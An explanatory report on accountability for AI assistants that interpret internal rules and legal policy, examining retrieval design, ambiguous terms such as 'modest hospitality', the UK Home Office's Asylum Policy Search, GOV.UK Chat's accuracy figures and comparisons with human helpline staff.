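# Accountability and review for AI tools that interpret internal rules and legal policy

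## What these assistants do and who decides what a rule means

A policy assistant is an AI system that answers questions from staff or the public about an organisation's rules or the law it applies. Organisations mostly adopt one because people do not read policies or cannot find them. adidas gave such a tool to a workforce of more than 65,000. Its legal team told SGI Europe, a sporting-goods trade publication, that it chose the tool because staff engaged little with policy documents and intranet pages. Staff now ask it about gifts and other subjects they find awkward to raise with a lawyer. Duke University's human resources office, which receives 4,000 to 5,000 phone calls a month, began piloting its own chatbot this year (*Pilot Launched for New Duke HR Chatbot*, Duke Today, 2026). The US State Department has a tool that answers from its rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual and Handbook.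 The tool runs in the background of a general chatbot with more than 62,000 users (Smith, 2026, *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*).

Suppose a company's rule lets staff accept "modest hospitality" from suppliers but sets no limit on its value. A supplier invites an employee to a £90 dinner. She asks the company's policy assistant whether she may accept, and it answers yes. The rule doesn't define "modest", so the answer depends on a judgement about what counts as modest, which can enter at several points between the question and the answer.

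### From question to answer

Most policy assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a set of source documents (the rules, guidance and past rulings) and gives the best-matching passages to a large language model, which writes an answer from them. One of the best-documented examples is GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from the UK government's published guidance.

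Somebody first has to choose which documents the assistant will use. Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record from October 2025, describes how a filter reduced more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000, mainly by removing types of document likely to contain personal data. The software then split those pages into some 700,000 chunks. Radical Compliance's *AI Chatbots and Policy Management* describes Ethos, the chatbot of an IT services firm with 23,000 employees. The firm loaded its ethics and compliance policies but left out HR policies, because those differ from country to country. If it had loaded only the global version of a rule that is stricter in some countries, employees in those countries would have received the wrong answer with no sign that anything was missing. The firm's compliance team also learned that a chatbot needs longer and more precise policies than human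 readers do, so whoever writes the longer version makes decisions about what the rule means before anyone asks the chatbot a question.

An assistant also has to work out what kind of question it has been asked. In GOV.UK Chat, a model sorts each message into a category, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance can answer, and responds accordingly. "May I accept this dinner?" could be a question about a rule or a request for advice. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, reports that a UK government team read the conversation logs of a similar system and found that answering straight away can mean misreading what the person needs. Our employee may not think to mention that the supplier is bidding for a contract, and an assistant that never asks will answer without that fact.

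Retrieval comes next. GOV.UK Chat converts the question and every chunk into lists of numbers that represent meaning, so the search can match a question to a passage that uses different words. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system then re-ranks the results with weights for different types of document, which staff set after reviewing every type on the site. Those weights reflect a judgement about which documents deserve priority. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) states that the language model plays no part in retrieval in the basic design. Newer "agentic" designs run searches as tools, sometimes in repeated rounds. In both designs, the model works from the passages that the search returns. If a company defines "hospitality" in an annex and the search misses the annex, the model will use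 the word's everyday meaning.

The operator also writes standing instructions for the model. Typical instructions, such as those for the policy question-answering system in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), tell the model to answer "based only on the given context", to admit when the context is insufficient, and to keep to three to five sentences. GOV.UK Chat's instructions confine the model to GOV.UK guidance, and the tool gives a partial answer when the guidance doesn't contain a complete one. These instructions discourage the model from making things up, but they help much less with the £90 dinner, where the model has the right passage but the meaning of "modest" is unclear. Whether the model should pick one reading, set out two, or send the employee to a person depends on a further instruction, which the operator may not have written, and a five-sentence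 limit favours picking one reading.

Small changes in the wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and 14 models with downloadable weights on 138 insurance scenarios, each phrased nine ways. One version asked "yes or no", another "no or yes", and another whether the policyholder was *not* covered. Such changes could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of people who had judged the same scenarios. Answers can vary even when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) put identical questions to leading models of the time more than once, with randomness set as low as possible, and the models sometimes named opposite sides as the winner. Both studies used models that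 are now old and questions that were hard by design, so their results are weak evidence of how often a current assistant wavers on a routine query, but they do give an operator reason to test the phrasing.

Then the model writes the answer, relying on its training where the rule doesn't settle the question. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that training pushes models towards a single confident interpretation and penalises hedging. In what the paper calls ambiguity collapse, a model gives one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones and bypasses the human process that would choose between them. In GOV.UK Chat, a further check by a language model screens the draft for tone, quality and any advice it might contain, so software again has to interpret what a sentence means.

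Citations come last. A link to the gift rule lets the employee read the words "modest hospitality" for herself, but it is weaker evidence of how the model arrived at yes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's own answer into a passage the model had not cited, left the supporting passage in place, and asked again. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the model cited the altered passage for 9 to 15 per cent of the statements; on a fourth set, from other web pages, it did so for about 3 per cent. They tested one small model and three variants of it, so the rates may not hold for the larger systems that companies buy. Instructions also affect which sources a model cites. *MM-BizRAG* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for businesses, includes a prompt that asks for "only the most important sources".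 A model following that prompt could easily leave out a passage that counts against its answer.

### Quoting, summarising, interpreting and applying

An assistant can do four different things with a rule, and a single fluent paragraph may contain all of them.

| Act | What the assistant might write about the dinner |
|---|---|
| Quoting | The rule's own words: staff may accept "modest hospitality" from suppliers |
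| Summarising | You can accept hospitality from suppliers within limits |
| Interpreting | "Modest" covers an ordinary restaurant meal |
| Applying | You may accept the £90 dinner |

Only the quotation leaves the rule unchanged, since even a summary can alter it by dropping "modest". Interpreting the rule means explaining what that word covers in general. Applying it also requires the facts of the case, and can go wrong even when the quotation, summary and interpretation are all correct. According to an article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq, a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still apply it incorrectly to a particular customer.

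During testing of Ethos, for example, a tester asked whether he could fly a foreign government official to Hawaii for $400. The bot approved the trip because the entertainment limit was $500. It used the right limit but didn't question why an employee would want to give a foreign official a holiday.

Organisations tend to describe their tools as summarising rules rather than applying them. The Government Digital Service states in its record for GOV.UK Chat that the tool provides "summaries of GOV.UK guidance only", but in the same record it promises "personalised answers". The more closely an answer fits one person's circumstances, the nearer it comes to applying the rule.

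Rules are hard to interpret when their terms are ambiguous or vague. A term is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings that fit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A term is vague when it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Modest" is vague because its meaning is clear, but no exact price separates a modest dinner from a lavish one. A definition can resolve ambiguity by choosing one of the meanings, but that meaning may still be vague. A cash limit removes vagueness about price, but it leads to answers like the one about Hawaii.

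### How organisations settle meaning without AI

Rule-writers often leave a word's meaning open on purpose and name someone to ask about it. SHRM, the American human resources association, has a template *Gift Acceptance Policy* that lets employees accept gifts and meals of "reasonable and normal value" up to a sum that each company fills in. It also directs them to consult management about whether any exchange of gifts is appropriate.

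In a larger organisation the question may go further, to a policy owner, the person or office with authority to say what a given rule means, such as a legal department. Some rulebooks give a clue to who that is. The Foreign Affairs Manual chapter on employees' public statements, the State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), has the line "Office of Origin: R/EX" under its title. That line identifies an office to ask, but does not by itself give the office final authority over the chapter's meaning. An organisation that wants one office to have that authority should say so.

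When a policy owner records a decision on what a rule means, that decision is a ruling, and it binds later answers until someone with authority changes it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress that in most institutions this step involves a recognisable procedure, traceable reasons and identifiable authors. People who disagree can therefore contest the reading or appeal to someone with authority to reconsider it. Courts have had the longest practice at this. Once a court settles an interpretation, precedent constrains later courts, so some judges decide no more than the dispute requires. Courts can also decline to rule on a question that reaches them too early.

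A legal department has similar options with the dinner, each with a different reach. It could publish general guidance for all staff, explaining that the rule exists to prevent favours and that price is one factor. This would help people read the rule without fixing its meaning. In a 2023 paper on bank chatbots, for example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau disclaimed any intention to impose obligations, define rights or interpret the law, as Mondaq notes. The department could instead issue a binding ruling that "modest" means no more than a stated sum per head, which every later answer would have to follow. Or it could decide only that this employee may go to this dinner, without ruling on anyone else's.

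The assistant's yes has none of these labels. It looks like a decision to the employee, but her company may regard it as guidance. If the assistant says yes to everyone who asks about a similar dinner, it affects the company much as a ruling would, although no policy owner has made one. The label has practical consequences, including for appeals. Under the heading for appeals and review, the Government Digital Service states that GOV.UK Chat neither makes nor assists decisions, and it lists no route of appeal.

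### Three meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about these tools also depend on what "responsible" means. The word has several senses, one of which is having a task. The public record for GOV.UK Chat names the Director of Products and Services as "senior responsible owner", which identifies whose job the tool is without implying fault.

It can also mean being to blame. Radical Compliance imagines an employee who keeps a printout of the chatbot's answer so that, if something goes wrong, they can say, "You can't blame me, I was just doing what the AI said!" The example is hypothetical and expresses a worry about why people might use the tool. Ethos received 3,300 questions in its first 18 months, far above the earlier rate, but better access would explain that increase just as well as a wish to avoid blame.

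Legal liability, meaning who must compensate or otherwise answer under the law, is a separate matter. A company can be liable for what its chatbot says even if the chatbot has no authority to change the terms of a deal. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares.

The task, the blame and the legal liability can fall on different parties. The legal department may have the task of maintaining the gift rule, the employee may be to blame if she hid the supplier's bid, and the company may be liable if the dinner breaks the law. Problems arise when people confuse these kinds of responsibility. For example, an organisation gives an assistant the task of answering gift questions, staff start to say that the assistant is responsible for them, and a bad answer then looks like the assistant's fault alone. But assigning the task does not determine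 who is to blame or who is liable.

### Four views of the assistant's yes

On one view, the assistant is a search tool that finds the rule, and the employee who reads it decides whether to accept the dinner. On a second, it is a way to apply rules more even-handedly, since one tool can treat every £90 dinner alike, while a hundred managers would each interpret "modest" differently. On a third, the organisation is accountable for what the assistant tells staff because it chose to give them the tool. On a fourth, the assistant's answers are official guidance, whatever the company calls them, and so need the same procedures as other official guidance, including a way to challenge them.

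## The view that the tool finds rules and staff decide

On this view, a policy assistant only makes it faster to search the rulebook. Staff already searched it with indexes and search boxes before they had AI assistants, and nobody thought those tools made their decisions for them. The employee with the dinner invitation is as responsible for her decision as if she had found the gift rule herself, which she could have done in twenty minutes.

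The argument works best where the documents are long, the tool points to the passages it used, and a trained official must sign off a decision that somebody else can overturn. Faster searching might improve such decisions by giving officials more time to think about each case. Asylum casework in the UK comes close to this description, and ministers there have defended an AI search tool on these grounds.

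### Asylum Policy Search and the "human in the loop"

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its caseworkers have to judge whether an applicant would face a reasonable likelihood of persecution on returning home, which depends on conditions in that country. The department publishes policy notes on those conditions, and other documents deal with individual requests for country information. Finding the right passage takes time, especially for new caseworkers.

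Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises these documents. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, reports that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service and that all asylum caseworkers have had it since July 2025. A caseworker might ask whether gay men face violence in a particular country, and the tool writes an answer from the notes.

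Officials defend the tool by saying there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act on or approve a tool's output before it takes effect. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says that caseworkers cannot decide a case with the tool alone and "need to access the full" country document. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) said that the department's AI tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". A refused applicant can usually appeal to a tribunal, where a judge looks at the case.

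Critics of the tool also accept part of this view. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson agree that in law the tool "cannot" replace the caseworker. From what is publicly known, they see no sign that caseworkers have handed over their decisions, and they see no legal problem if someone uses a summary as an aid and still considers the source material in full. But they doubt the claim that the tools "do not" replace any part of the process, because that depends on what busy caseworkers read.

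### What the pilot measured

The Home Office piloted Asylum Policy Search between October and December 2024 in two of its decision-making units. Fifty caseworkers used the tool and logged 270 cases, while 30 worked without it and logged 214. The department reports that caseworkers with the tool spent an average of 37 minutes less per case on country research. They saved about 12 minutes before interviewing the applicant and about 25 minutes when writing the decision. Both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases probably don't explain the difference.

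These figures come from caseworkers' own records. The department picked the two units because they were available, and it warns that they may not represent the rest. The group without the tool also logged more cases per person, about seven compared with five, and the evaluation gives no reason for the difference. It also doesn't give the normal time for country research, so readers can't tell what share of the work 37 minutes represents.

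Users said the tool had given them enough information and references for 82 per cent of queries. Of the 39 people who answered a survey after the pilot, 79 per cent were confident that its answers accurately represented the country notes, and 5 per cent, or about two people, were not. Only 54 per cent said they would continue using it, although it apparently saved them more than half an hour a case. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly.

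Confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who has read only a summary can't know what it left out. The department also checked a sample of decisions from each group, recording the results in Calibre, its quality-assurance tool. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and the evaluation concludes that Asylum Policy Search did not appear to affect the quality of decisions. But it gives neither the sample size nor the proportions, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the check would have caught. The check also covered finished decisions rather than the answers Asylum Policy Search gave. The barristers would have measured how often the tool picked up or missed the relevant facts.

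The pilot also included checks for over-reliance, mainly interviews with ten users, and the interviews suggested that it wasn't happening. Interviews are a poor test for this, since people who rely too heavily on a tool may not notice.

### Figures that belong to another tool

People arguing about Asylum Policy Search often cite figures for Asylum Case Summarisation, a separate tool that summarises applicants' interview transcripts. In that tool's pilot, specialists checked every summary before users saw it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. After the tool's wider rollout in April 2026, Home Office experts sampled 203 summaries and failed 22 per cent at a first assessment, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an October 2026 article from an immigration-law network. Neither percentage measures how well Asylum Policy Search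 reports country policy.

| | Asylum Policy Search | Asylum Case Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| What it summarises | Country policy documents | The applicant's interview |
| Time saved per case in the pilot | 37 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Expert check of its text in the pilot | None reported | 9% removed |
| Doubts among pilot users | 5% not confident in its accuracy | 23% not fully confident in the summary |
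| Expert check after rollout | No failure rate published | 22% of 203 failed a first assessment |

Critics have mixed up the two tools in other ways. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that a pilot user of the policy tool complained about missing source references, but in the department's evaluation that complaint is about the interview tool. The barristers likewise assume that the policy tool gives no references, although its users said it mostly gave enough.

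Still, the government has published no figures to replace the borrowed ones. When an MP asked about the error rates of AI tools in asylum casework, Norris answered on 20 April 2026 with the 9 per cent figure for the interview tool and gave none for Asylum Policy Search. The public therefore doesn't know how often Asylum Policy Search is wrong, although every asylum caseworker can use it.

### Oversight since the rollout

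Another of the minister's answers, dated 13 April 2026, is the fullest official account of how the department supervises the tool. Norris told Parliament that Asylum Policy Search was by then fully rolled out and that caseworkers had received "comprehensive training" on it beforehand. All staff had also been required to complete a general course called "AI for all". Caseworkers could report problems to a dedicated inbox, and subject experts were continuing to test the tool with the team responsible for country policy. There was no standard operating procedure for using it, and the department had not decided whether to publish its data protection assessment.

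Two weeks later, Norris added that caseworkers must read "all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant" before deciding, and that quality checks assess whether they considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim. These safeguards suit the interview tool better than the policy tool. Country notes are not specific to the claimant, and the department writes them itself, so a caseworker could meet both requirements as worded without reading the whole note behind an answer. The policy tool does make caseworkers open the full note, but the barristers point out that they could open it without considering it fully.

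Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, called the oversight "internal and reactive". They argued that a human signature at the end does little to help when the tool has already shaped what the caseworker sees. Their complaint about the inbox overlooks the expert testing that the minister had described, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that this testing had ended, EIN reports. Open Rights Group found no quality check on the text that Asylum Policy Search generates and no plan for an independent audit. The department said it had no audit because its tools were "still in early deployment and iteration", according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. By then, caseworkers had been using the policy tool for more than a year.

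The 2025 evaluation recommended continuous monitoring after any rollout, followed by a full evaluation, and said that a larger sample was needed to judge value for money. Open Rights Group's analysis, as EIN reports it, found that the average monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29 per cent. The savings in the pilot have therefore not yet shown up as faster decisions overall. Staffing or a different mix of cases could explain both changes, so they are not evidence that the tool slows caseworkers down.

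### Objections and the government's replies

The barristers' main challenge to the "human in the loop" defence is to ask how the tool saves time if caseworkers read all the source material as well as the summaries. They suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent.

This argument is stronger against the interview tool than against the policy tool. Search can save time by finding the right note sooner, without anyone reading less of it. But about two-thirds of the saving came when caseworkers were writing decisions, and the evaluation doesn't separate time spent looking for a passage from time spent reading it. The defence would be much more convincing if the department had measured how much of each note caseworkers read with and without the tool.

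Another complaint, from Open Rights Group, is that the tool produces "summaries of summaries", because the country notes already condense other material. The group also says the notes are slow to update. A qualification such as "in rural areas" could disappear when an official writes the note or when the tool summarises it. The government's closest reply is that caseworkers have to open the full note. This lets a careful reader catch a bad summary, but it doesn't correct a note that is out of date. Caseworkers without the tool would face the same problem, so only the tool's own summarising counts against it.

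The group also objects that the tool draws almost entirely on Home Office documents. Many pilot users wanted improvements too, such as more sources. The department replied in its evaluation that it had deliberately limited what the tool could do to protect caseworkers' autonomy and avoid over-reliance.

Applicants don't know what the tool produced for the caseworker. The barristers argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that AI is in use and how, and to see its output. They think this applies most strongly to interview summaries, which applicants are well placed to correct. Applicants can read and dispute a published country note, but they can't dispute a misleading summary of it unless they see the summary.

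The opinion quotes a freedom of information response in which the department explains why it does not tell applicants about the interview tool. The department described the tool as an additional aid that does not remove the need to review the full transcript. This reason again depends on the caseworker reading everything. According to Illingworth, Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the department does not specifically tell applicants about its use of AI. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. The department says it is completing the entries retrospectively because development began before registration became mandatory.

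The model can also change. Open Rights Group warns that Microsoft's service regularly updates and replaces model versions, so a tool's behaviour may shift without the Home Office's knowledge or control. The group makes this point about the interview tool, but the policy tool runs on the same model and service. In response to concerns about the interview tool, the department has said that the tool "does not learn and change based on user interaction". That statement does not rule out changes made by the supplier. Regular expert testing would be the obvious way to notice such changes, but it has stopped for Asylum Policy Search.

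The barristers also question whether the department needed AI for this job. The department writes the country notes itself, so it could make them clearer or add better headings, and caseworkers could use an ordinary word search, which can't invent text. In the pilot, caseworkers with the tool were quicker than colleagues without it, but the pilot did not test whether better-written notes would have saved as much time.

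### The legal position

Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presents the opinion in stronger terms than *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making*, a statement from Jackson's own chambers, Doughty Street. That statement refers to a "significant risk" of unlawfulness. The opinion describes the failure to inform applicants as "likely to be unlawful", but most of its other findings describe risks that depend on how caseworkers use the tools. For example, if a caseworker relies on a summary that omits relevant information, the decision may be unlawful because the caseworker never considered that information.

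The barristers also say that the department has a duty to inquire into a tool's accuracy before adopting it. They think the department could breach that duty if it never measures how often Asylum Policy Search is wrong, how the tool affects decisions, whether it is biased, or whether something simpler would do. This argument applies however individual caseworkers behave, and it is harder to answer without an error rate.

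The government's *AI Playbook*, its guidance for departments on using AI, calls for clear review processes and human checks on high-risk decisions. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the playbook's principles and referred to the pilots when explaining this. The playbook came out in February 2025, after the pilots had finished but before the full rollout. The barristers doubt that the playbook as a whole is legally binding on the department, but they expect courts to consider it when judging whether the department acted reasonably and fairly.

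Someone also made a freedom of information request for more of the pilot's evaluation material, and the department refused. The Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, upheld the refusal on 8 June 2026 in the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The department could withhold the material under exemptions for policy still in development and for information provided in confidence by others. The decision did not assess whether the tools were accurate or lawful.

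Open Rights Group said in March 2026 that the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges" by applicants, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. No challenge to Asylum Policy Search appears to have reached a court by late October 2026. Anyone who brings one may struggle to show that the tool affected their case, because the department doesn't give applicants the answers their caseworkers saw.

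## The view that one tool applies rules more evenly than many people

If one manager thinks a £90 dinner is modest and another thinks it is lavish, the company treats two employees differently for no good reason. A policy assistant that gave both employees the same answer would avoid this.

The fair comparison for a policy assistant is with the people who would otherwise answer questions about the rules. They also make mistakes. They forget exceptions, remember an old version, or guess because they're busy. If a company rejects an assistant because it is wrong one time in ten, its employees will go on asking colleagues, who may be wrong more often.

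### How accurate people are

Few organisations publish figures on how often their staff explain rules correctly, but some are available for Canada's tax agency, whose contact centres received more than 32 million calls in 2024–25. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 calls between February and May 2025, asking general questions about tax and benefits. Its auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each of three areas.

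| Area | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The startling 17 per cent figure covers only general questions about individual taxes, and general questions make up about a fifth of the calls that staff answer. The auditors don't explain why staff did much better on general questions in the recordings than in the test calls. If the recordings contained the usual share of these questions, there were only about ten such calls in each area, so the percentages from the recordings are rough.

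The agency rated its own accuracy much higher. Since 2019 it had reported rates above 87 per cent, based on evaluators who listened to selected calls. When the auditors reviewed a sample of these evaluations, they found one call that an evaluator had marked as accurate after assessing only one of the answers, although the others were wrong.

Some of the errors may also reflect how the agency managed its staff. Accuracy and completeness together counted for 9 per cent of an employee's performance score, while keeping to schedule and handling calls quickly counted for 45 per cent. Better incentives might have produced better answers, so a tool that outperforms these staff would not necessarily outperform well-managed ones.

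The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, and to other publicly available AI tools. Charlie answered two correctly and the other tools answered five. Charlie was then a rule-based system, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its score is weak evidence about tools built on language models. The other tools' score is more relevant and looks far better than the staff's results, but a tool that was right 60 per cent of the time would get at least five right in nearly a quarter of such tests.

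The Canada Revenue Agency switched its chatbot, Charlie, to generative AI in November 2025. *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (iPhone in Canada, 2025) reports that the agency claims about 90 per cent accuracy in tests before release, but says it can't confirm the rate in real use without reviewing every interaction. Reviewing a random sample of interactions would give a usable estimate.

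### GOV.UK Chat's 90 per cent

Ian Murray, the British minister for digital government, has claimed that his government's chatbot already does better than people, telling The Times that it was "much more accurate than the human context". The chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, draws on about 80,000 pages of official guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS) quietly opened it to users of the GOV.UK app in March 2026, and it officially went live on 15 May, according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*.

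The government's fullest published evaluation is the Government Digital Service (GDS) report *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which covers two pilots with more than 10,000 users and about 26,000 questions. It reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers. According to GDS's technical account, the automated tools include language models.

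The 90 per cent accuracy figure is more demanding than it sounds, because an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content. A true but incomplete answer can therefore fail, and GDS says that many of the inaccurate answers are of this kind. The tool answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope, and GDS doesn't say whether the accuracy figure covers only those it answered. If it does, about 79 per cent of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

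The evaluation also doesn't report how many of the failures were harmful or how accuracy varied by topic. The team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the second pilot, but the evaluation doesn't state whether the 90 per cent figure comes from that sample. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because the test questions and ideal answers are not public, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record for the pilot version.

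GDS compares the tool with earlier versions, industry benchmarks and widely used consumer AI assistants, but not with people. The "previous process" entry in the official record reads "There is no comparable legacy process", although the government wants the tool to relieve its helplines. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, referred to "independent evaluation" of the tool's effectiveness, but GDS itself ran the accuracy tests it describes, with help from experts in other departments. The Canadian results make Murray's claim plausible, but to support it, someone would have to put the same questions to GOV.UK Chat and to helpline staff and score both by the same standard.

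The Times published some tax questions that Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, put to the tool. He asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. The tool answered that he would still be eligible because the scheme "does not have an upper income limit". But parents lose the benefit at a well-known £100,000 cliff edge. The rise would take him exactly to that figure, but the tool's reason was wrong and could mislead anyone who earned more.

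Neidle also asked whether he would have to declare and pay tax on two MacBooks sold on eBay for £1,300. The tool answered that this depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. LBC reports that he called the answer "stupid" because capital gains tax doesn't apply to a MacBook.

An expert who looks for weak spots will find more errors than an ordinary user would, so these examples don't refute the 90 per cent figure. LITRG, a group that advises people on low incomes, gives a slightly broader picture in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). In its test, the tool gave a good answer about when savings interest requires a tax return, but wrongly told someone giving a house to their sister that no capital gains tax would be due. LITRG found that the tool was less than 90 per cent accurate on tax, although it gives no figure and says its sample was much smaller than the government's.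 It doesn't report trying the same questions on the tax helpline.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Even if a tool makes fewer mistakes than people, its mistakes may be harder to notice. Imagine 100 questions about a company's rules, each asked by 1,000 people. Each question has one right answer and one wrong one. Staff give the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, at random. The tool gives the wrong answer to ten of the questions every time, and the right answer to the other 90.

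| | Staff | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 100,000 | About 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Questions that produce wrong answers | All 100 | 10 |
| People misled on each of those questions | About 200 in 1,000 | All 1,000 |
| Chance that two people who ask the same question get conflicting answers | 32% | 0% |

The tool gives half as many wrong answers, which is a large benefit. But when two people put the same question to staff, there is a 32 per cent chance that one gets the right answer and the other the wrong one (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If they compare answers, they'll know that one of them is wrong. Two people who ask the tool always get the same answer, so comparing them won't reveal a mistake.

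A second opinion from people also helps more than one from the tool. If an employee asks three colleagues and goes with the majority, her chance of a wrong answer falls from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent, the same as with the tool. Asking the tool three times does not reduce the chance of error.

But conflicting answers are useful only if someone sees both. In practice, people rarely ask three colleagues, and taxpayers who ring a helpline seldom compare answers with other callers. The scattered errors in the Canadian contact centres could also go uncorrected after they were found. The auditors reported that when a quality check identified a wrong answer, nobody acted to give the caller the right one.

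Staff who took the same course or read the same unclear page may also all make the same mistake. Suppose each general question about individual taxes had one right and one wrong answer, and staff had a 17 per cent chance of getting each one right. Two callers would then both get the wrong answer about 69 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among staff would be wrong more often than a single staff member. The example's 20 per cent random error rate therefore favours staff in one respect, because it assumes that their mistakes are independent.

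The view also assumes that the tool is perfectly consistent, which real tools are not. Flanagan, a writer for the consumer group Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It refused, but gave a different reason on her third attempt. Consistency is one of the six criteria that the Government Digital Service uses to evaluate the tool, but the published results don't include a score for it. So the claim that the tool treats people more evenly has less public evidence behind it than the claim that it is accurate.

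Identical answers can also be unfair when people's circumstances differ. LITRG told GOV.UK Chat about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the pensioner would have to repay a winter heating payment. The tool answered "No", but repayment depends on total income, with a threshold of £35,000. The answer is right for a pensioner with no other income but may be wrong for one who also receives rent. The tool then suggested checking total income, but someone who read only the first line would miss that. A good helpline adviser would ask about other income first. GOV.UK Chat can also ask clarifying questions, but GDS introduced them for ambiguous questions, and this one seems clear to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

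A shared error should at least be easier to fix, since a company can correct one tool more quickly than it can retrain a thousand people. However, the Government Digital Service says it cannot make fixes to GOV.UK Chat aimed at particular questions, because every improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. It could still ask a department to rewrite an unclear page. Until someone corrects the error, it can reach many people. The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

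Tools for staff can spread errors in the same way. Global News (2025) reports that the Canadian tax agency told MPs it was looking to AI, along with better training, to help its call-centre staff give more accurate answers. If that works, callers will get fewer wrong answers. But if all the staff consult the same tool, a caller who rings back for a second opinion may hear the same mistake from a different person.

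### Reading legal texts with a model

Some lawyers think a language model could also help courts read contracts more consistently. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) propose using models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. They argue that the usual methods are expensive and leave judges too much room to reach the result they prefer, whereas a model is cheap and other people can repeat the estimate.

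Their opening example is the word "flood". After Hurricane Katrina, with billions of dollars at stake, insurers refused to pay for water damage in New Orleans because their policies excluded floods. Policyholders replied that the word didn't cover water let in by badly built levees. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises before deciding that "flood" unambiguously covered both natural and human causes. A Louisiana appeal court found the word ambiguous, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision. The judges disagreed about "flood" much as the two managers did about "modest".

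Arbel and Hoffman used ten models to measure how closely the exclusion was related to phrases for different causes of damage. The results supported the broad reading of "flood". But they accept that no model can determine how close the relation must be for a meaning to be unambiguous, and they leave that choice to judges.

Arbel and Hoffman tried GPT-4 on a prenuptial agreement. The husband's payment depended on how long the couple had been married when either of them filed "a" petition for divorce. The wife filed after seven years, withdrew the petition, and filed again after ten. The first date gave her $2.7 million and the second $4.2 million. A Florida court chose the first, while GPT-4 favoured the second. If every court used the same model, couples with the same wording might get the same result, but that result could still be wrong. Arbel and Hoffman themselves warn that a sensible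 answer is not necessarily correct.

Another of their tests shows what an organisation may lose by making a tool's answers uniform. They repeatedly asked three models whether a loan agreement could be read as allowing early repayment. They set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of an answer, high enough for the answers to vary. On a scale from 0 for no to 100 for yes, the average was about 41, with answers spread on either side. That spread suggested that some readings of the contract did allow early repayment. A company that wants every employee to get the same answer would set the temperature as low as possible. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that answers can still vary at that setting, but the company would see less of the variation that might indicate an unclear rule.

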